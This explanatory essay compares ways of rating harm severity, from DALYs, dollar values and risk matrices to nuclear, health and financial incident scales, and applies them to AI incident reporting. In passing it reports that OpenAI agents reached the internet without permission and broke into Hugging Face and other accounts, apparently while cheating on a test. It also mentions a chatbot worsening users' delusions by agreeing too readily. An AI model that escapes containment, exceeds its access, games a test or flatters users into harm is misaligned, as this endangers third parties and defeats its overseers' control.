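Health researchers compare illnesses with deaths using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. As *Differences across the lifespan between females and males* explains, a death counts as the number of years the person could still have expected to live. An illness counts as the time people spend ill, multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries*, from the Global Burden of Disease study, applies this unit to hundreds of conditions in 204 countries and territories.

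The study's weight for mild anxiety is 0.03. According to *Input Data and Methodological Summary for Anxiety disorders*, this level describes people who tire easily and find it slightly difficult to concentrate, remember things and sleep, but who can still manage their daily activities. If the person who died was 40 and would have lived another 50 years, the comparison is:

- one death: 50 DALYs;
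- mild anxiety: 100,000 people × 1 year × 0.03 = 3,000 DALYs.

By this measure, the anxiety is 60 times as bad as the death. A year of mild anxiety for about 1,700 people would be as bad as the death (50 ÷ 0.03).

The best argument for DALYs is that they count everyone's health equally and reveal large harms that people would otherwise overlook. One case of mild anxiety attracts little attention, but 100,000 cases add up to a lot of poor sleep and lost concentration. A health service that focused only on preventing deaths would leave most ill health untreated.

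The ranking depends on disability weights, which can seem arbitrary. Researchers estimate them from surveys. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) combined answers from about 60,000 people. Each person read short descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one. The more respondents agree on who is healthier, the further apart the weights of the two conditions are. The results depend heavily on wording. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after the researchers added to the description that the person has difficulty communicating and relating to others.

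Even an error that large wouldn't change this ranking. The death would be worse only if the weight for mild anxiety were below 0.0005. The lowest of the 235 weights is 0.003, for slightly impaired distance vision, so any condition on the list would outrank one death if 100,000 people had it for a year.

A more serious weakness is the link between illness and death. Choosing the healthier of two living people shows how illnesses compare with each other, but not with death. To place death on the scale, the researchers also asked about the benefits of different life-saving and health-improving programmes. The European surveys didn't produce valid answers to this question, so Salomon and colleagues based the comparison between anxiety and death on the weakest part of the data, an earlier web survey in which 93% of respondents had higher education.

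The weights are also designed to measure health, not general welfare. In the Dutch benefits scandal, DALYs would count a parent's depression but not the loss of a home or the unequal treatment itself.

### Putting a price on risk

Money can be used to compare a wider range of harms. The value of a statistical life is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. It doesn't measure what a person would accept in exchange for certain death. The US Department of Transportation put this value at $13.2 million in 2023 prices. At that rate, 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying.

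On this measure, the anxiety is worse than the death if people would pay more than $132 each, on average, to avoid a year of it, and many people in rich countries probably would.

Rich people can pay more than poor people to avoid the same harm, so a measure based on willingness to pay could rate harm to the rich as worse. The department therefore uses one figure for everyone, whatever their income. That is fairer, but the figure no longer reflects what the particular victims would pay.

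A company's expected legal costs are a much worse measure of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a rough calculation for copyright violations by a chatbot on a medium-sized platform:

One way to rank harms is by the damages they can be expected to cause each year. If 1% of 3.6 million yearly queries are relevant, and the system fails on 0.6% of those, it commits 216 violations a year. If 0.2% of violations lead to legal action, with damages of $31,591 each, the expected damages are about $14,000 a year.

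Ranking harms by the cost of lawsuits helps a company estimate its legal exposure, but it leaves out 499 of every 500 violations because nobody sues over them. A harm would count as mild simply because its victims couldn't afford a lawyer.

### The prices implied by the thresholds

Schemes that pair a number of casualties with a sum of money seem to set a price on a life, whether or not their writers meant to. Dividing the money by the people gives these rates:

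| Threshold | Implied rate |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | $20 million per person killed or seriously injured |
| Original RAISE bill | $10 million per person killed or seriously injured |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | About $100 million per person, reading its vague terms as 2,000 people and $200 billion |
| Harm scale, start of level 3 | $1 million per casualty |
| Harm scale, start of level 5 | $100,000 per death |

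A low dollar rate per death means financial losses reach the threshold more easily than deaths do. The two state figures are fairly close to the Department of Transportation's $13.2 million, while the rate at the harm scale's top level is about 130 times lower. The harm scale's rate is also inconsistent. The top of level 4 pairs a million deaths with $10 billion, which is only $10,000 per death.

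SB 53's rate looks less reasonable for injuries. The Department of Transportation values a serious injury at about a tenth of a death, so it would value 50 serious injuries at roughly $70 million, while SB 53 sets its corresponding property threshold at $1 billion.

Two thresholds joined by "or" don't have to mark equally serious harms. A school might send a child home for a fever above 38°C or for vomiting once because either is enough, without considering the two equally serious. Similarly, lawmakers may set a high threshold for property damage because insurers already deal with it or because early estimates are unreliable.

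This defence works well for SB 53, which only has to sort events into reportable and not reportable, but less well for the harm scale, which is meant to compare harms. When two losses are both rated "catastrophic", readers will assume they are about equally bad, even though Saeri and colleagues warn against this.

### The human-rights test

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under these principles, a company judges the severity of a harm to human rights by three criteria:

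- scale, or how grave the harm is;
- scope, or how many people it affects;
- remediability, or whether anyone can restore the victims to a situation at least as good as before.

There is no formula for combining the criteria, and a harm can be severe by just one of them. The death is as grave as a harm to one person can be, and nobody can remedy it. The anxiety is mild and probably temporary, but its scope is large. If a company can't deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. Most assessors would probably put the death first, though the text doesn't require this.

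The strongest reason to use this test is that it focuses on what happened to each victim, including wrongs with no medical or market value. It treats unequal treatment and the loss of a family home as harms in themselves. Under the principles, a company also can't make up for violating some people's rights by doing good elsewhere, whereas someone adding up DALYs could subtract the benefit from the harm.

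The lack of weights is a drawback because two careful companies could apply the principles to the test case and reach opposite conclusions. A defender could reply that weights matter only when the criteria conflict, and that fixed weights would hide a moral judgement inside a number. If a company has to write down its reasons, the people it harmed can at least dispute them.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, has adapted the test for AI. Its committee on AI adopted the method, called HUDERIA, in November 2024 as non-binding guidance for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider a harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and are meant to consult people the system could affect. If the Dutch tax authority had used such a method, then before suspending anyone's payments it would have had to ask how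 a wrongly accused family could recover.

Reversing a harm and remedying it aren't quite the same. The Dutch state can repay a family's money with interest, which largely reverses the financial loss. It can pay compensation for years that a child spent in care, but it can't give those years back.

### Can many small harms outweigh a grave one?

Some philosophers would rank one death above anxiety in any number of people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker, Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, no matter how many people are watching.

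He argues that we must weigh each viewer's complaint against Jones's separately, and missing part of a match is trivial compared with agony. Nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance, however large it is. By the same reasoning, no anxious person in the test case has a complaint nearly as strong as that of the person who died, so it makes no difference whether 100,000 people are anxious or 100 million.

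Alastair Norcross had already argued the opposite in *Comparing Harms* (1997), on the grounds that people accept such trades all the time. Governments set speed limits higher than they would if they cared only about preventing deaths, and drivers gain mostly convenience. If small benefits to millions can justify a few deaths on the road, it is hard to insist that small harms can never add up to something worse than a death.

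Scanlon's supporters can point out that each driver gains from the speed limit and runs only a tiny risk, whereas Jones is certain to suffer and gains nothing. Before a company releases a chatbot, nobody knows which users it will harm, so releasing it resembles setting a speed limit. Once a particular user is in danger, the case resembles Jones's. A regulator could therefore reasonably add up small harms when setting rules for a whole class of systems, yet give priority to the person in danger when responding to an incident.

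There is also a problem with ranking the death first in every case. Consider these four harms, using the published weights for anxiety and the same 50 years for the death:

| Harm | DALYs |
|---|---|
| One death | 50 |
| Severe anxiety in 1,000 people for a year | 523 |
| Moderate anxiety in 10,000 people for a year | 1,330 |
| Mild anxiety in 100,000 people for a year | 3,000 |

People with severe anxiety have lost pleasure in life and think about suicide, so many readers would agree that 1,000 such cases are worse than one death. In each later row, the condition is milder but ten times as many people have it, and it seems plausible that each row is worse than the one before. But someone who accepts all three comparisons seems committed to saying that the mild anxiety is worse than the death. To avoid this, they must reject one of the comparisons or deny that a chain of them makes the last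 harm worse than the first.

In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?*, Alex Voorhoeve (2014) defends a position in between. Smaller harms count against a grave one only if they are relevant to it. Roughly, a smaller harm is relevant if a person could reasonably avoid it for themselves instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. You may save your own legs rather than a stranger's life, but you may not let the stranger die to spare yourself a headache. On this view, enough cases of severe anxiety could outweigh a death, but mild cases probably never could, however many there were.

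This fits most people's intuitions better than either extreme, but it needs a line between relevant and irrelevant harms, and two almost identical harms could fall on opposite sides. It also breaks the chain in the table, because mild anxiety can outweigh moderate anxiety, and moderate can outweigh severe, but mild anxiety doesn't count against a death at all.

Harm is rarely this uniform in real cases. Among 100,000 people with mild anxiety, a few may become much worse. If 1 in 20,000 died as a result, the second system would have caused five deaths, and there would be a strong reason to rank it first even on Scanlon's view. A rater should therefore find out whether the mild harm is mild for everyone before settling the philosophical question.

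### How a risk matrix can reverse two risks

All of these approaches rank harms that have happened or will happen. When companies don't know whether a harm will happen, they often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a rating in each box. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such a grid can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

The simplest risk matrix has two levels, high and low, for both likelihood and loss. For example, a likelihood above 50% could count as high, as could a loss above $500,000. The risk is then high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium if only one is high.

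| | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5% | $700,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| Risk B | 35% | $400,000 | Low | $140,000 |

Risk B is four times as large, but a company that followed the matrix would deal with risk A first.

The same problem affects all risks whose likelihood (as a fraction) and loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75, as they do in both of these cases. Among such risks, those the matrix rates medium have expected losses below $125,000, while those it rates low have expected losses of at least $125,000. A company that used these ratings to choose between a medium risk and a low one would therefore do worse than if it chose at random.

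The trouble arises when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, which is normal because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Cox also found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share, sometimes less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Adding more boxes doesn't fully solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve on a graph, but the boxes have straight edges, so some boxes will always contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours. Cox worked out rules that at least keep the highest and lowest ratings apart. In a three-by-three matrix that follows them, every risk in the lowest likelihood row gets the lowest rating, however severe it is. That is a poor way to rate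 AI catastrophes, because a one-in-a-billion chance and a 10% chance could both fall in that row.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested whether a risk matrix would put real risks in the wrong order. They rated 12 infections that Canadian patients could have caught from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer. The matrix put these infections in the right order, although its "low" rating covered risks that differed by a factor of about 1,000. It ranked a smaller risk above a larger one only after they added artificial cases based on a curve fitted to the data. They advise people to keep using matrices to "inform, but not drive" decisions.

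Some AI developers use formulas with similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's method, which scores each danger from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

The middle bracket, severity, covers how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, but not how many people it affects or how badly it hurts them. A brief power cut and a brief gas leak could therefore get the same severity score. According to the evaluation, it is also unclear how the developer arrives at the scores it multiplies.

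Rough numerical estimates would often be better than verbal ratings. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes estimating AI risks to the nearest order of magnitude, within defined bands, and writing down the assumptions. The paper acknowledges that the estimates would still be partly subjective. But an assessor would have to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, both of which could be called "unlikely".

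### What order alone can support

If raters can't agree on numbers, they might try to use only the order of the levels. An ordinal scale supports a conclusion only if the conclusion stays the same when the level numbers are replaced with any others that keep the same order.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* describes a test of how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress. After consulting experts, the researchers changed the test's severity levels from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top level now counts ten times as much as the lowest nonzero level, up from three times.

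Suppose chatbot A fails twice at level 2, while chatbot B fails once at level 3 and once at level 0. With the original numbers, A averages 2 and B averages 1.5, so A looks worse. With the new ones, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.5, so B looks worse. The order of the levels hasn't changed, so the order alone can't show which chatbot is worse.

Some conclusions hold whatever numbers are assigned to the severity levels. B's worst failure is still worse than A's. Also, suppose two systems have the same number of incidents and, for every severity level, the first has at least as many incidents at or above that level as the second. Then the first system is at least as bad. This rule can't rank every pair of systems.

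Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, tried to get a full ranking from order alone. They used 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, which record the type of harm and the group of people it affected. Their method has three steps:

1. Rank the affected groups by how severe harm to them is taken to be.
2. For each type of harm, work out what share of the annotations concerns each group.
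3. Plot a curve that rises by an equal step for each group, and measure the area under it. The result, between 0 and 1, is higher if more of the harm falls on the groups at the top of the ranking.

Political and physical harms ranked highest, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need attention most urgently. They also report that the results stayed stable when they tried different orderings of the groups and added errors to the data.

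The method needs less information than DALYs or dollars, which is useful when incident reports are vague. But it doesn't really avoid assumptions about distance, because the equal steps in the curve are themselves such an assumption. If each annotation concerns one group, the area works out as

(average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of groups,

so the score is just an average of ranks in another form.

Suppose there are three ranked groups, and one type of harm falls entirely on the middle group while another falls 60% on the lowest and 40% on the highest. The first scores 0.50 and the second 0.43, so the first looks worse. But if harm to the lowest, middle and highest groups counted as 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the first would average 0.40 and the second 0.46, and the order would reverse.

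A second limitation is that the severity ranking depends on which group is harmed, not on how badly. If vulnerable people rank above businesses, a vulnerable person's minor inconvenience outranks a small firm's bankruptcy. Because the score uses shares, it also ignores the total amount of harm, so a type of harm with ten incidents can score the same as one with 10,000. The score is better for showing who bears a type of harm than how bad that harm is.

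### Whether numbers and permanence belong in severity

In the human-rights test, severity includes the number of victims and the difficulty of repair. Other schemes separate these from severity. A vulnerability score, for example, doesn't depend on how many customers a flaw affects.

There is a good case for recording the number of victims alongside the severity for each person. In the test involving teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury. But the researchers estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT reaches far more teenagers. Someone choosing a chatbot for one child needs the failure rate, while a regulator deciding which company to inspect needs the harm estimate, so a single combined rating would mislead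 one of them.

Reporting the harm to each person separately from the number of people affected also makes it unnecessary to settle the debate about adding up harms. A follower of Scanlon can look first at the worst harm to one person, and a health economist can multiply the harm per person by the number of people. If a framework gives only a combined rating, such as "4", neither can work out how severe the harm is or how many people it affects.

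For harm to one person, permanence is largely a matter of duration, which DALYs already include. At the published weight, complete hearing loss amounts to 0.215 DALYs if it lasts one year and 10.75 if it lasts 50. Adding points because the loss is irreversible would count its duration twice.

Salomon and colleagues found evidence that people can judge severity and duration separately. They told some respondents that the conditions would last a week and others that they would last a lifetime. The two groups' judgments of the conditions correlated almost perfectly (0.981).

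Permanence can also matter in another way when a harm affects a whole society. A government can repeal a bad law, but an authoritarian takeover may remove the means of correcting any later mistake. Counting the years of harm to people alive today would miss much of that loss. Schemes that cover such harms should therefore record irreversibility separately and explain whether they mean a permanent injury to a person, such as a lost limb, or a society's lost ability to correct its mistakes.

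### Where the approaches agree

The approaches disagree about the test case but agree about many others. If one harm is worse for each victim, affects at least as many people and is at least as hard to repair, nearly everyone will rank it higher. The Dutch benefits scandal was worse than the Hugging Face breach on all three counts. A patient who dies after a missed sepsis alert is harmed more than one who recovers in intensive care.

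Nearly all of them also agree that numbers matter when the harms are of the same kind, so ten deaths are worse than one. The main exception is the philosopher John Taurek, who argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that there is no duty to save the larger group.

The serious disagreements arise when a few people suffer a grave harm and many suffer a mild one, as with chatbots. Even then, all sides need to know how badly each person was hurt, how many were hurt and how long the harm lasted.

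## Proposals for a common severity scale

Nuclear regulators, health authorities and financial supervisors already share rules for judging how serious an event is. Some of those rules would help with AI failures, and the OECD has designed a common form for reporting such failures. A single severity scale for every AI failure would be more ambitious than these measures and probably worse.

### Weakened defences on the nuclear scale

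The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, calls levels 1 to 3 incidents and levels 4 to 7 accidents. The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below, so the distances between levels are meaningful, unlike on most AI scales. A single death from radiation is level 4, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident is level 5, and Chernobyl is level 7.

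Raters consider three things separately:

- harm to people and the environment;
- damage to the barriers and controls that contain radiation at a large plant;
- weakening of the safety measures that prevent accidents or limit their effects, which the IAEA calls "defence in depth".

The event gets the highest of the three ratings. If safety measures failed but nothing worse happened, the rating can't go above level 3. It can reach level 3 only if the failure of every measure could have led to an accident of level 5 or higher. Raters can also add a level for problems such as poor procedures or a weak safety culture.

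This rule would suit the events of May 26, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission. The escape hurt nobody, so a scale based only on harm would give it the lowest rating. A rater using an AI version of INES would ask what the agents could have done and how many safeguards remained to stop them. The rater might assign level 2, or level 3 after adding a level because the warning signs never reached the people who handled the July outage.

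The IAEA encourages countries to share events at level 2 or above, within 24 hours if possible. Under a similar rule, other companies could have heard about the agents six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. GovAI wants companies to report near misses, and severity ratings would help officials decide which reports to read first.

Counting safeguards is harder for AI, however. INES counts independent layers of safety, but an AI developer's layers may all depend on one piece of software. In July, flaws in a single shared service let the agents out. The IAEA also excludes security-related events and malicious acts from INES, but an AI scale would have to cover them.

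### Diseases that countries must always report

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require some diseases to be reported before harm builds up. Countries must immediately tell the WHO, the UN's health agency, about a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever the circumstances.

For other events, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* lists four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? A country must report the event if the answer to any two is yes.

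An always-report list for AI could include any case where an agent breaks into another organisation's computers without permission. The Hugging Face breach would then have been reportable in California. It might have been reportable under the four questions too, since it was unexpected and the agents also got into accounts at other companies.

A list works best when people can easily recognise what is on it. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but two engineers may disagree about whether a developer has "lost control" of a model. "The agent used a password that nobody gave it" is a better entry because engineers can confirm it from the logs.

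A clear list also leaves less room for excuses not to report. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* found that most of the national officials who had reported an event to the WHO said they had relied mostly or completely on the decision instrument. Only 5% said they had ever decided not to report a potential emergency, but one of the reasons was "maybe fear of its impact", and an AI company has at least as much to fear from a report.

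### Several thresholds and one cause in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out when a failure is "major", which means the firm must report it. The failure must affect a critical service and cross at least two thresholds, such as:

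- more than 100,000 clients affected, or more than 10% of those using the service;
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical service;
- effects in two or more EU countries;
- costs and losses of more than €100,000.

Other thresholds cover lost data and damage to the firm's reputation. A malicious break-in that may lead to data losses counts as major even if it crosses no other threshold. A bank that suffered the Hugging Face breach would probably have had to report it, unless a break-in by agents trying to cheat on a test didn't count as "malicious".

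DORA's most useful rule for AI requires a firm to treat repeated small failures as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and would together meet the test for a major incident. Most firms must check for this every month.

Roughly 630,000 ChatGPT users a week may show signs of psychosis or mania. If the chatbot made 1 in 5 of them worse for the same reason, the 126,000 people affected would exceed DORA's threshold for clients, but at 1 in 10, the total would be 63,000, which is below it. The rule gives a clear answer only if the rate at which the chatbot makes people worse is known, and OpenAI hasn't published that rate.

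Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a single cause. A broad cause, such as "the chatbot agrees too readily", could group nearly every case of delusion together, while a narrow one, such as a particular model update, might group very few.

DORA's thresholds for geographic spread and duration wouldn't work here. A popular chatbot would meet both every day, because it always operates in several countries and its effects always last more than 24 hours. Gomez and colleagues found the same problem with the cross-border criteria in their escalation framework. The number of people harmed is a much better threshold for this kind of case.

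### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD has proposed a common set of facts to record about each incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 criteria from 88 candidates in four existing frameworks and databases. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 filled gaps.

Seven of the 29 are mandatory:

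- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

For severity, the person submitting the report chooses from hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". These labels come from the OECD's 2024 definitions, which leave "serious" vague. The submitter could be a developer, a regulator or a victim, and these groups may have very different ideas of what is serious.

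The numbers that would let someone else check the label, such as deaths, injuries, financial losses and people affected, are optional. That seems the wrong way round, because a reader who knows that a failure injured 12 people can choose a label but can't work out the number of injuries from the label "serious". The form also has no separate field for how long the harm lasted or whether anyone could repair it. Sidhu and colleagues report that a proposal from Georgetown University does cover whether a harm can be remedied.

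No national regulator appears to have adopted the OECD form as its own. The most concrete progress is at the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose AI committee agreed in 2025, at the OECD's request, to turn the form into a standard. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation by the project's editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 fields and a target date of October 2027. The standard won't specify who must report an incident, to whom or when.

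The draft defines "incident" more broadly than the OECD does, as an event that results or can result in harm. A near miss, such as a missed case of sepsis that a nurse catches in time, is therefore an incident under the draft but a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Garris says the committee wants to stay compatible with the OECD's form, so it should at least require a separate field for whether the harm happened.

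The EU intends to align with the OECD but has done less to match the details. A European Commission official co-chaired the OECD's expert group, and in its draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act, the Commission says it seeks to align "wherever possible". But what companies must report still depends on the Act's legal definition of a serious incident, and the Commission has its own reporting form.

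Sidhu and colleagues find that the Commission's form focuses narrowly on harm to users, while the OECD's also covers groups such as children, workers and the general public. The difference could matter a lot in a case like the Dutch benefits scandal, because the model's users were tax officials, not the families it harmed.

### Three possible designs

Governments could make AI severity ratings more consistent in three main ways. They could adopt one scale for all failures, similar to the MIT tracker's harm scale. They could keep the existing schemes and publish a table matching their levels. Or they could have everyone record the same facts about a failure and use those facts to rate it under each scheme.

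This table tests each design against the reasons that ratings differ:

| Why ratings differ | One scale | Translation table | Shared facts, separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes rate uses, abilities, events or flaws | Works mainly for events | Many ratings have no match | Works if the record states what is being rated |
| They cover different harms | Solved if the scale includes every harm | Gaps remain | Records harms that a scheme doesn't rate |
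| They set different thresholds | Solved | Differences are visible but remain | Anyone can apply another scheme's threshold |
| They treat likelihood differently | Solved by imposing one method | Can't separate likelihood from severity | Solved if the record keeps them apart |
| Only some add up small harms | Needs a grouping rule | No help | Officials can group reports by cause |
| Raters disagree | Helps a little | Repeats the original errors | Shows whether they disagree about facts or levels |

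A translation table can't reliably convert ratings between frameworks because their levels don't line up. An EU serious incident could involve anything from one badly injured person to a million deaths, so it could match level 2, 3, 4 or 5 on the harm scale. Translating in the other direction also fails, because level 3 covers 1 to 99 casualties and SB 53's threshold of 50 people falls within that range. A rater who knew only the level couldn't tell whether an event had crossed the threshold.

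Links between schemes work better for deciding which report a company should file, because nobody has to decide which failure is worse. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that when AI fails at a financial firm that already reports under DORA, only incidents involving fundamental rights need a second report under the AI Act. DORA's rules apply if a bank's lending software breaks down for two days, but the bank may also have to use the AI Act's process if the software refuses loans because of applicants' ethnicity.

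Recording shared facts is the best of the three designs. A report on the Hugging Face breach could list the injuries (none), the cost, the data that the agents read and whether a human directed the attack. California, the EU and the MIT tracker could then each rate the breach under their own rules. Their ratings would still differ, but readers could see which rules caused the differences.

Vulnerability scores can already be published with the choices behind them. Microsoft and the NVD did this for the Copilot flaw, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. If they had published only "critical" and "high", outsiders could not have judged which had the better case.

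This design won't resolve the conflict between EU and California rules over which events a developer must report, because only lawmakers can change those rules. The design also depends on honest reports, and a company may not know how many people it has harmed when the first report is due. INES handles this with a provisional rating that officials correct later. AI regulators could treat reported facts the same way, marking each number as known, estimated or unknown.

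### The case against one scale

A single scale is a reasonable goal. Journalists and ministers can't learn eight schemes, and the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) shows that one number can help the public understand an unfamiliar danger. But there are three serious objections to a single scale.

**Schemes serve different purposes**, and a single set of severity levels would suit some of those purposes badly. A security team needs to know which flaw to fix first, while a court needs to know how much a victim has lost. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven ways reporting systems can differ, beginning with their policy goal. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, proposes separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction.

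A shared scale doesn't have to trigger any legal duties. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, doesn't require plants to classify events on INES, but it sends the IAEA ratings for events at level 2 or above. An AI scale could likewise be used without being written into law. Lawmakers might still tie penalties to it, though, because a ready-made number is a tempting threshold for a fine or a ban.

**A single severity number doesn't show which harm occurred.** INES avoids most of this problem by rating only radiation and nuclear safety. A nuclear plant worker's death in a fall, for example, gets no rating. AI failures cause many kinds of harm, so "level 4" could mean lost savings, mass surveillance or thousands of deaths. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that putting such different harms on one scale involves value judgements about their relative importance.

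Supporters could publish the type of harm next to the number, or a separate number for each type, as the MIT tracker does. Either change would be an improvement but would lose much of the simplicity that made one scale attractive. Taking the highest number, as INES does, would count only the worst harm, even if the same person suffered many others.

**An error in a common scale would affect every government that used it.** The harm scale that Gomez and colleagues used didn't have a suitable category for psychological distress. If every government had used that scale and acted only at level 4, all of them could have missed the chatbot case. With several schemes, an incident missed under one can be caught under another. The Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold, but OpenAI reported it to the EU.

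A defender of one scale could reply that people notice errors in a widely used scale sooner, and that one correction fixes them for everyone. The nuclear scale, INES, shows that this can happen but can take years. The IAEA and its partners have revised it several times since 1990, but in April 2018 countries were still reviewing a draft that took account of the 2011 Fukushima accident (IAEA, 2018). Such delays could matter more for AI, which changes much faster than nuclear reactors do.

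A shared form can also spread errors, since a fact it omits may go unrecorded everywhere. That is easier to fix, because a regulator can add a question without changing anyone else's ratings. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more of the fields mandatory. Regulators could start by requiring the number of people harmed.
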